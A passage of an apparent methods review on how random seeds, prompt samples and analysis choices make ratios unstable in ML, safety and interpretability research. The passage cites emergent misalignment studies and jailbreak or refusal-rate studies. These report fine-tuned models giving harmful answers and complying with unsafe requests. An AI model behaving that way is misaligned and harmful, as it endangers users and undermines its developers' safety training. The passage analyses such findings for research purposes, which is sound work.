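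Steps within a single task are even more dependent on each other. Hong and colleagues broke four of their tasks into steps and found that, at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, more people in the LLM group than in the comparison group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing only the furthest step each person reached. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the LLM group got further.

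## Retraining experiments: how much results change with the random seed

Adding prompts cannot make up for a small number of training runs, so the precision of a ratio between two training methods depends largely on the coefficient of variation (CV) across runs. To measure this CV, researchers have to train the same system several times, changing only the seed.

### Identical runs that looked different

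In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. They trained it ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The two curves were far apart. A t-test averaged over the course of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which would have looked like a clear improvement if the groups had been two different algorithms.

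One split cannot show how often this happens, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will always look significant. A t of 9 is still surprising. If the results of ten runs follow a bell curve, comparing the best five with the worst five typically gives a t of only about 4. The runs probably fell into two clusters, one of which learned much better than the other.

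Ratios between algorithms were just as unstable. On the same task, DDPG earned an average reward of 5,037 and PPO earned 3,043, a ratio of 1.66. Combining the intervals that Henderson and colleagues give for the two averages, and allowing for only five runs each, gives an interval for the ratio of roughly 0.9 to 3.2. Average reward also depended on the code, with three implementations of a third algorithm averaging 1,939, 834 and 205. The last had a standard error of 256, so the interval for a ratio with it as the baseline would have no upper limit.

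Later work developed methods for handling such cases. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) calculated how many seeds a comparison needs, and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended reporting interval estimates instead of single scores when benchmark results come from only a few runs.

### When a lucky seed is no better

Image classifiers vary less, but the variation can still exceed the differences between competing methods. Picard (2021) found seeds that differed by 1.3 percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For most of the benchmark's history, less than one point separated the two best methods. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) cites this result and work by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) as evidence that seed variation makes methods harder to compare. Jordan then asks whether the models trained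 with lucky seeds are actually better.

Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times with different random seeds, scored every copy on one half of the test images, and checked whether the best copies also did well on the other half. The top quarter on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the second. The seed changed which images each network got wrong, but hardly changed its accuracy on new images.

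A simple model explains the result. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If errors on different images are independent across runs, the variance of the test score between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For fully trained networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The true variance in accuracy on new images was about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set.

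The formula also provides a check for other studies. The sum is largest when every question is equally hard, so the variance cannot exceed $\bar\varepsilon(1-\bar\varepsilon)/n$, the ordinary sampling variance for $n$ questions. If the standard deviation across runs is clearly larger than the ordinary sampling error, luck on individual questions cannot explain it, and the models must really differ.

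Jordan's result is the best argument that seed variation can be harmless, but even then ratios can mislead. The average network was 94.42% accurate and some seeds exceeded 95%, so a researcher who picked one of those seeds could report over 10% fewer errors than average for a model that is no better. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.149 percentage points, which is 0.16% of the average accuracy but 2.7% of the average error rate.

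Jordan also names two exceptions, unstable training and a shift between the training and test data. Fine-tuning a large version of the language model BERT was unstable, and different seeds produced models of different quality. Many safety experiments include a data shift by design, since they train a model on one kind of data and test it on another.

### Language models

Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the starting weights and the data order. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent across seeds. The two outliers were among the ten runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. If one run in five goes wrong like this, about half of all three-run studies will contain no such run and so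 will underestimate the variation.

Models trained with different seeds often chose different answers even when their accuracy was similar. Agreement between two such models was typically about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A ratio based on an average over many questions may therefore be stable across seeds even when a ratio based on a few questions is not. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much the pretraining seed matters in large ones.

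Fine-tuning results still vary in large models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three random seeds.

| Measurement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 | 6% |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 23% |
| Words of reasoning per question | 132 | 148 | 152 | 7% |
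| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% | 112% |

They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, but they are comparing the 7.7-point range of the three scores with a margin of ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, it is fairer to compare the standard deviation across runs, 4.4 points, with the standard error, 1.7 points, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even 2.3 is larger than the standard error, so by the check derived from Jordan's formula these models do differ in quality.

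Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the score is too noisy to compare training recipes but that the length of the reasoning is stable. Relative to their means, the two vary about equally, but the effects on them differ greatly in size. Changes to the training recipe moved the score by less than seven points, while fine-tuning cut the reasoning from about 1,010 words to an average of 144, a ratio of 7.0. The original model is a single released model, so only the three new runs contribute training noise, and the 95% log interval for the ratio is 5.8 to 8.4. Three seeds at this CV are enough to detect a sevenfold effect but not a 5% improvement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest single-run effect on the score would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect half as large would take 40.

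### A mean CV of 28%

*PolyPythias* and the Greek models had fairly stable average scores, but *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports much more variation. It adapts a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs, using only ten labelled images per data set. Its method, soft prompting, leaves the model unchanged and learns a few vectors to insert into the model's input. Across eight data sets with three seeds each, the CV ranged from 12% to 43%, with a mean of 28%.

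Nearly all of this variation came from training. The standard deviation averaged 0.17 points across repeated tests of a finished prompt with new sampling seeds, compared with 3.6 points across repeated training runs.

They also repeated the experiment with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and report that soft prompting's spread was on average 7.9 times as large as LoRA's. That figure is the mean of eight ratios, one of which is 36.9. Their geometric mean is 3.4, and dividing soft prompting's average standard deviation by LoRA's also gives 3.4. LoRA's standard deviation was on average about 9% of its mean score.

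The new seeds also change the accuracy comparison. The paper's main claim, that LoRA and soft prompting tie at 14.2 points each over twenty data sets, rests on single runs. On the eight data sets with repeated runs, soft prompting averaged 14.0 with the original seed but 9.8 and 10.2 with the two new ones. The original seed may look better partly because the authors chose the prompt lengths using its results. Averaged over all three seeds, LoRA leads 12.3 to 11.3 on these eight data sets.

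A CV measured in one experiment may not hold in another, even a very similar one. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small cybersecurity model trained with four seeds on each of several text collections. On one benchmark, the CV was 29% with one collection and below 2% with two others. Published standard deviations can also be too small if they are calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of by one less, as is usual for a sample. On another benchmark, the four seeds scored 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.043. Dividing by three instead of four gives 0.050.

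### From a CV to the width of a ratio's interval

Suppose a study compares two training methods with $n$ independent runs each, and both have the same CV across runs. The squared CV of each mean is then $\text{CV}^2/n$, and the delta method's 95% log interval becomes the estimated ratio multiplied and divided by

$$\exp\left(t\,\text{CV}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\right)$$

The two groups share one CV, so the runs from both can be used to estimate it, which gives $2(n-1)$ degrees of freedom. The invented experiment has two different CVs, so its interval was calculated with the more cautious 4 degrees of freedom for five runs per group. For a CV of 0.28 and three runs per group, the exponent is 2.776 × 0.28 × 0.816 = 0.635, and the factor is 1.89. A measured doubling would have an interval of 1.06 to 3.8.

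| CV across runs | 3 runs per group | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 20% | 1.57 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| 28% | 1.89 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 44% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 67% | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These factors are for planning a study. An interval for actual results should use the CVs of the runs that produced them. A CV estimated from three runs can easily be half or several times the true value. The two largest factors in the first column are too small, because Fieller's interval has no upper limit when there are three baseline runs and the CV is above 40%.

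A study planned so that its expected interval just excludes 1 has too few runs, because half of all repetitions would miss the effect. At a CV of 28%, a study needs about nine runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5.

With only one run per group, the spread between runs can't be measured, so the coefficient of variation (CV) has to come from another source. If the CV is known to be 28%, the 95% margin of error on the ratio between two runs is a factor of exp(1.96 × 0.28 × √2), or about 2.2. Two runs of the same method could therefore differ twofold by chance.

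### Do safety behaviours vary more than accuracy?

A rate of bad behaviour is often much lower than an accuracy score, so the same spread in percentage points gives a larger CV. Rates of a particular behaviour can also vary more in absolute terms. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier with ten seeds. On one data set, accuracy was 0.510 ± 0.022 (a CV of 4%), while recall, the share of positive cases that the model found, was 0.590 ± 0.256 (a CV of 43%).

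The gap makes sense for a classifier that is close to guessing. If half the cases are positive, a model that labels everything positive and one that labels nothing positive are both 50% accurate, but their recall is 1 and 0, respectively. A refusal rate can behave in a similar way, because it depends on the model's threshold for refusing. Models trained with different seeds can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable requests about equally well but refuse at different rates because their thresholds differ.

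*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence for safety training. They trained 150 small models using 25 pretraining data sets, three pretraining seeds per data set, and two seeds per pretraining run for the later training, which included safety data. They measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests. The choice of data set accounted for about half of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for about a third, and the later training for about a fifth. These shares are imprecise, but they imply that a study that repeats only the later training misses nearly two thirds of the variation due to random seeds.

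Fixing the seed also removes less of the variation between runs than it seems to. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware, then compared which requests the models refused. The resulting models were barely more similar to the original than models pretrained with a different seed were.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmless data, with five seeds per data set, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model then fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. The ratio between these shares is 1.12, but the ratio between the corresponding refusal rates (27% and 18%) is 1.5.

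That case is weaker evidence of real differences between seeds than it looks. With 440 requests, luck on individual requests can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Fraser and colleagues had twenty combinations of model, data set and training length, and the largest of the twenty ranges across seeds could reach about eight points by chance alone. Their main finding is more secure, because fine-tuning on harmless data made the models substantially less safe in every combination.

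Safety rates seem to vary more across seeds, relative to their size, than accuracy does. Small question sets probably cause part of the difference. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of gender bias varied widely across seeds, and they suspect this is due more to unreliable bias tests than to real differences in bias.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. It is a good test case for ratios in safety research because many groups have measured it and the rates they find depend on many choices.

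Some of those choices have nothing to do with seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected after the fact and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Either choice can change a reported multiple more than threefold without any retraining.

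Schreiber and Goldstein then tested the effect of the seed. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. A judge model scored the answers to 240 prompts for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is the drop in alignment from the secure to the insecure version. Five models had a significant effect with at least one seed:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Larger effect divided by smaller |
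|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 2.9 |

With seed 100 alone, Schreiber and Goldstein would have found emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 models, both above 200 billion parameters. With seed 200 alone, they would have found it in 5 of 12, including one with 30 billion. They report the 2 models that were significant with both seeds. This is a cautious count, but the apparent size threshold depends on requiring significance with both seeds.

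All five effects are larger with seed 200. If the five comparisons were independent, the same seed would produce the larger effect in all of them by chance about once in 16 times. But they are not fully independent if a seed fixes the same order of training examples for every model, because some orders may produce more misalignment than others.

Pooling the five pairs gives a CV of about 44%, well above the 28% from the vision-language study. This estimate is rough because it uses only two runs per model, and it excludes the models that never showed the effect. The average effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 is 3.4 times that in Qwen3-235B, and with this CV the log interval for that ratio is about 1.1 to 10. This is evidence that the effect is larger in DeepSeek-V3.1, but how much larger is very uncertain.

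The effect was more consistent when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. All 12 became significantly misaligned on the same benchmark, although its questions about safety and harm are closer to the medical advice than to the code.

Some evidence also suggests that differences between runs may be mostly measurement noise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for runs that learned the training data at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned. The largest gap in alignment between such runs shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, as Jordan's explanation predicts. But they varied the schedule instead of the seed, and they tested only one model and one data set.

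### When researchers train only once

Retraining is expensive, so some papers substitute a cheaper measurement. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safe and helpful, sampled new answers from the same trained model five times because retraining every model would have cost too much. The paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining. In the vision-language study, resampling answers would have captured about a twentieth of the standard deviation.

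*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a better compromise. It estimates the seed variance from the conditions that were trained more than once and adds it to the intervals for the others, because resampling the prompts cannot show how a result would change with another training run. This assumes that all the conditions are about equally variable. That assumption would have failed badly in *VectraYX-Nano*, where the coefficient of variation was 29% with one text collection and below 2% with others.

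In the largest comparison of emergent misalignment so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen data sets, with only one seed for each of the 104 combinations. They calculated intervals by resampling the test questions, and they state that these intervals leave out variation between training seeds. They also argue that training randomness cannot explain the difference between a misaligned model and its harmless control, because both used the same seed. That does not follow, because the two models learn from different answers, and the same seed can raise measured misalignment in one and lower it in the other.

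Each model's overall score averages thirteen separate training runs, which reduces the variation due to the seed. If each run had a CV of 44%, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, and the thirteen contributed about equally, the average would have a CV of about 12%. A ratio between two models would then be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, scored 0.565 and the next, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.306. Their ratio of 1.85 would have an interval of 1.3 to 2.6, so Ministral-3-14B would probably still rank first if the models were retrained. Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220. Although the published intervals separate them, their ratio is only 1.07, and a second set of training runs could easily reverse the order.

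## Repeated interpretability measurements: ablations, features and circuits

Retraining shows how much a model's behaviour varies between runs. Interpretability researchers add another measurement on top of the trained model, often an ablation, in which they switch off one component and record how much the output changes. The change is hard to judge by itself, because removing almost anything from a network disturbs it a little. Researchers therefore often divide it by the change that follows from ablating a random or matched component:

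$$\text{ablation ratio} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the chosen component}}{\text{effect of ablating a control component}}$$

### A ratio of 6 and a ratio of 2

Han and Kim (2026) computed this ratio in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* for two models that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the image, then did the same to a control area of equal size outside it. Replacing the ventricle changed the estimate 6.0 times as much as replacing the control area in one model and 2.0 times as much in the other.

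They then checked how much the random choices mattered by running two independent batches of ablations, each with new pixels and control areas. The reliability, meaning the share of the variation between patients that is not due to the random draws, was between 0.90 and 0.98. Few interpretability measurements have such good evidence of repeatability.

A repeatable measurement can still depend on the experiment's design. The ratio of 2.0 comes from replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames of the video. When Han and Kim replaced it only in the two frames that experts had outlined, the ratio for the same model fell to 0.95, because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. A team that tried only the two-frame version would have concluded that the model ignores the ventricle. The ratio also depends on the population, as the architecture with a ratio of 6.0 on adults had 3.4 on children.

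Han and Kim also trained the second model with three seeds and report that their preferred score varied eight times less across seeds than the usual one. They compared coefficients of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean), which are meaningful only if zero is the natural baseline. Their score was 0.515, 0.508 and 0.513, and random guessing would give 0.5. Its CV is 0.7% measured from zero but 30% measured from 0.5. The usual score has a CV of about 8% measured from its own chance level, so relative to chance it varies less than their preferred score.

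### Rerunning the random control

When the control effect is close to zero, the choice of control components can determine the ratio. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after "A B ... A". Xu ablated the heads that seemed to do this and, as a control, the same number of random heads in the same layers.

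Xu first used one random set of control heads per condition, and later drew eight more sets for three openly available models of similar size. The random seed changes which heads are ablated but not the models.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | After ablating the induction heads | After ablating the first random set | Eight further random sets, mean and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.90% | 1.12% (0.75–1.95%) |
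| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0% | 6.55% | 6.73% (3.85–15.60%) |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0% | 36.05% | 8.02% (0.65–28.30%) |

In OLMo, every random set left accuracy within one percentage point of its starting value, so the first set was representative. But the ratio is still unstable. The first set lowered accuracy by 0.10 points, which gives a ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The other eight raised it by 0.12 points on average, which gives −7.9. The difference between the two ablations is much steadier, at 0.85 points with the first set and 1.07 with the others. Ratios of this kind are unstable because a good control has almost no effect, so the denominator is close to zero.

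Pythia's control result varies widely with the random set ablated. Ablating the first set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, more than any of the eight later sets did. Xu tested several explanations and found none that was consistent. The ratio is −0.13 with the first set, −1.0 with the average of the other eight and 1.2 with the lowest of them. The average effect of the eight sets is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so Fieller's interval for the ratio would have no upper limit.

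For OLMoE, the ratio for the same four induction heads is 1.4, 7.5 or 13.5, depending on the text and the measure. In Xu's main analysis it is 1.4, because ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 4.80 points and ablating four random heads lowered it by 3.50. Xu attributes the low ratio to these layers containing many other heads related to induction. But in the table, which uses a broader selection of heads, none of the nine random sets lowered accuracy by more than 0.95 points, so an unlucky draw of four heads may explain part of the low ratio. On ordinary web text, ablating the induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as the control did, and the model's score for the correct word 13.5 times as much.

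The most consistent controls come from Xu, who pretrained a small model six times and tested its recall of a code word from earlier in a text. The method selected a different set of heads in each of the six runs. Ablating the selected heads sharply reduced recall, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. In one run, ablating the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%. Ablating one control set left accuracy at 84.7%, and ablating another left it at 83.1%. The selected heads clearly matter, and the difference from the control is 68 to 70 points with either set. However, the ratio of the selected heads' accuracy drop to the control's is −173 with the first set and 58 with the second.

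### Effects that vary between prompts

The effect in the numerator also varies, even when researchers measure it exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often use, has 32,491 of them. To measure an edge's effect on a prompt, they ran the model on that prompt, then ran it again while feeding the edge the signal from an altered prompt, for example one with a different year in it. The effect is

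$$S = Y_{\text{altered edge}} - Y_{\text{original}}$$

where $Y$ measures how strongly the model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones.

No step in this measurement is random, so repeating it on the same prompt should give almost exactly the same effect. Across prompts of the same type, however, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean (a CV near 0.5). Méloux and colleagues call this variation instability, but part of it may be a real property of the model, since an edge can matter more in some prompts than in others. The average effect is still well defined, and researchers can estimate it precisely with enough prompts.

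Exact measurement requires two runs of the model for every edge on every prompt, so researchers usually approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that signal changes very slightly. Like the delta method, this approximates a curve with a straight line. The standard deviation of an edge's EAP score across prompts often exceeded the mean, giving a CV above 1.

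For a ratio of two average effects, the margin of error follows from the formula for training runs in the previous section, with independent prompts in place of runs. If both effects have the same known CV, so that the multiplier is 1.96, the 95% margins are these factors:

| Prompts per effect | Exact effects, CV 0.5 | EAP scores, CV 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 1.29 | 1.66 |
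| 100 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.09 |

On a single prompt, two edges with the same average effect could easily appear to differ fourfold, or sixteenfold with EAP. With 100 prompts, the exact ratio is accurate to within about 15%, and running them usually takes much less compute than a second training run. Measuring both effects on the same prompts narrows the margin further if the effects rise and fall together. The table's margins are too narrow for a ratio to a random edge whose average effect is close to zero, because such an edge can have a CV far above 1.

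Using more prompts does not remove the approximation error in EAP scores. Méloux and colleagues found that these scores were generally smaller than the exact effects. The error varied from edge to edge, so it may not cancel in a ratio, as it would if EAP shrank every effect by the same proportion. A ratio of two EAP scores from a million prompts would have a very narrow interval around a number that may differ from the ratio of the exact effects.

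### Circuits from resampled data

Researchers often then select the highest-scoring edges and call them a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. This step turns continuous scores into yes-or-no decisions, so a small change in an edge's score can move it into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tested the whole procedure on three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its developer's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three standard tasks: choosing the right name in a short story, matching a verb to its noun, and naming a year later than one in the prompt. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap data sets from the original prompts and searched for the circuit again using each one. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in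 at least one of them.

The mean index was 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, this means that they share about 72% of their edges, so the agreement is better than 0.56 suggests. The mean also conceals large differences:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its noun | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Choosing the right name | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
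| Naming a later year | not given | 0.42 | 0.33 |

For verbs in GPT-2 small, all 100 searches found the same circuit. Some of the low index values come from very small circuits. With one group of settings, the instruction-following model's circuits for names had 3 to 12 edges. Two three-edge circuits that share two edges have an index of 0.5.

Agreement was also higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new data sets of the same kind (mean index 0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). This is surprising because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. The circuits' error rates, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's, also varied widely between the tests. For names in Llama-3.2-1B, the error rate was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new data. The tests probably differed in something besides the resampling, so the bootstrap figure of 0.56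 may overstate how much circuits would change if another team collected its own prompts.

The choice of method can affect the results more than the data does. In the instruction-following model, two settings of the same search found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the year task. The circuits shared only 3 edges, but their error rates were 20% and 19%. A claim about how well some small circuit reproduces the model's behaviour can therefore be stable even if a claim about a particular edge is not. Conversely, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for verbs were fairly consistent but gave different answers from the full model on 80% of prompts.

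A few edges are still selected after most changes of method. Méloux and colleagues pooled 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A ratio for one of those seven would measure a component that most analysts would have selected.

### Features that depend on the seed

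Everyone who studies a model works with the same attention heads and edges, but sparse autoencoder features can differ between studies because each autoencoder learns them in a separate training run. Researchers call an autoencoder's full set of features a dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. Each feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the model's activity. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two dictionaries separately by each direction, and counted a pair as shared if both methods produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features.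 For a much smaller Pythia model, two dictionaries of 33,000 features each shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

If a second team trains its own dictionary on Llama 3 8B, it therefore has about a 30% chance of finding a match for a feature the first team chose at random. Without a match, it cannot recompute that feature's ratio.

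Other studies found much better agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it tested only two. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier reports that dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Those dictionaries were smaller and used an older design, which was also more stable in Paulo and Belrose's own tests.

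The largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The smaller model and dictionary probably explain much of the gap between 75% and 30%, but the study also required a match in only one of the two directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

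The features that failed to reappear had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable features, then four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to the dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activity and to the model's predictions. The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the model's activity in every dictionary, which suggests that each dictionary divides that region differently. A ratio for the combined effect of many features is therefore probably more repeatable than a ratio for one rare feature.

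### Choosing where to ablate a feature

Even when two dictionaries contain the same feature, researchers often measure its effect at different tokens (words or pieces of words). A feature can be active at hundreds of tokens in a collection of texts, and researchers typically ablate it at the one where it is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary, since each dictionary computes its own activity levels.

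To isolate the problem, Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting weights, so that a given feature meant the same thing in each. They differed only in one training choice each, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. For Google's Gemma-2-2B model, two of these dictionaries gave the same token for only 13.9% of features. Random picks from the tokens where the feature was active would have matched 3.5% of the time. Agreement fell as Noël added more text, because there were more tokens to choose from.

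Agreement was higher between Google's own published dictionaries, but still below half. Noël matched features across 15 pairs of these dictionaries, and the share of matched features measured at the same token ranged from 30% to 48%. Among features with nearly identical directions, the share reached about 60%.

The measured effect depends heavily on the choice of token. In one of Noël's analyses, differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67% of the variance in effects, and differences between features accounted for 17%. If each feature is measured at one token, the ratio of two features' effects may therefore reflect the tokens more than the features.

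Noël then measured all six dictionaries at the same tokens. The share of variance that looks like disagreement between dictionaries about particular features fell from 7.6% to zero for Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% for the smaller Gemma-3-1B. With another reasonable rule for picking the common tokens, the smaller model's figure was 6.3% instead of 2.4%, so its improvement depends partly on the rule. These results cover only features that were active at the same tokens in all six dictionaries. For those features, the ranking by effect largely carried over from one dictionary to another. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that causal importance was not a property of a feature at all, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after controlling for the token.

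### A ratio that moves from 0.68 to 1.69

Noël also compared rarely active features in a trained dictionary with similarly rare features in a random, untrained one. The comparison used the Hodges–Lehmann ratio, the median of all the ratios between a value in one group and a value in the other. With $m$ treated values $y_i$ and $n$ baseline values $x_j$, it is

$$\hat R_{\text{HL}} = \operatorname{median}_{i,j}\left(\frac{y_i}{x_j}\right)$$

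taken over all $m \times n$ pairs. In the invented experiment, the five treated and five baseline runs give 25 ratios, from 1.5 to 21. The 13th largest is 6.0, compared with 5.0 for the ratio of means. No one has to pair the runs, because every treated run meets every baseline run.

The median also makes the estimate resistant to extreme values. If the worst baseline run had shown misbehavior in 60% of answers instead of 6%, the ratio of means would have fallen from 5.0 to 1.1, while the Hodges–Lehmann ratio would have stayed at 6.0. This resistance is useful if the 60% is a recording error, but it is a serious weakness if one run in five really has a rate that high. The same issue arises with features, because a median mostly leaves out the size of the largest effects. In nine of Google's dictionaries, the top 5% of features accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect.

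Noël measured each feature's effect by how much its ablation changed the model's probabilities for the next token. With 40 features in one group and 35 in the other, the Hodges–Lehmann ratio was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.96, so the trained features appeared to matter less than random ones. But ablating a very active feature changes the model's internal state more than ablating a weakly active one, so Noël then divided each effect by the size of that change. For the same features, model and texts, the ratio became 1.69, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.50, and the trained features now appeared to matter more.

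The two ratios differ by a factor of 2.5, so the ablations in the random dictionary must typically have been about 2.5 times as large. Both ratios are defensible. The first compares the effects of switching the features off, and the second compares how strongly the model responds to a change of a given size. Dividing by the squared size would also be defensible, because for small changes this measure of effect grows with the square of the size of the change. That would raise the ratio to roughly 4.

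The two intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of 1. Each describes how much the ratio would vary if Noël drew other features and analysed them in the same way. It does not account for how the ratio would change under a different analysis. With a hundred times as many features, the intervals would be about ten times narrower but still on opposite sides of 1. A narrow interval therefore does not show that the ratio is robust to the choice of token, control or normalisation.

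Noël's comparison of trained dictionaries with partly trained ones, whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values, shows the same pattern. Across eight such comparisons, the ratio ranged from 1.01 to 2.30, and six of the eight intervals excluded 1. Running only one comparison would have given no indication of this range.

Comparisons with a completely untrained dictionary were much more consistent. When effects were divided by the size of the change, features in one of Google's dictionaries had 2.27 times the effect of untrained features (interval 1.93 to 2.66). For Noël's own dictionary, trained on far less text, the ratio was 2.10 (interval 1.84 to 2.42). Training therefore roughly doubled the effect per unit of change in two dictionaries of very different origin, at least in this model and with this normalisation.

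### The same code on another GPU

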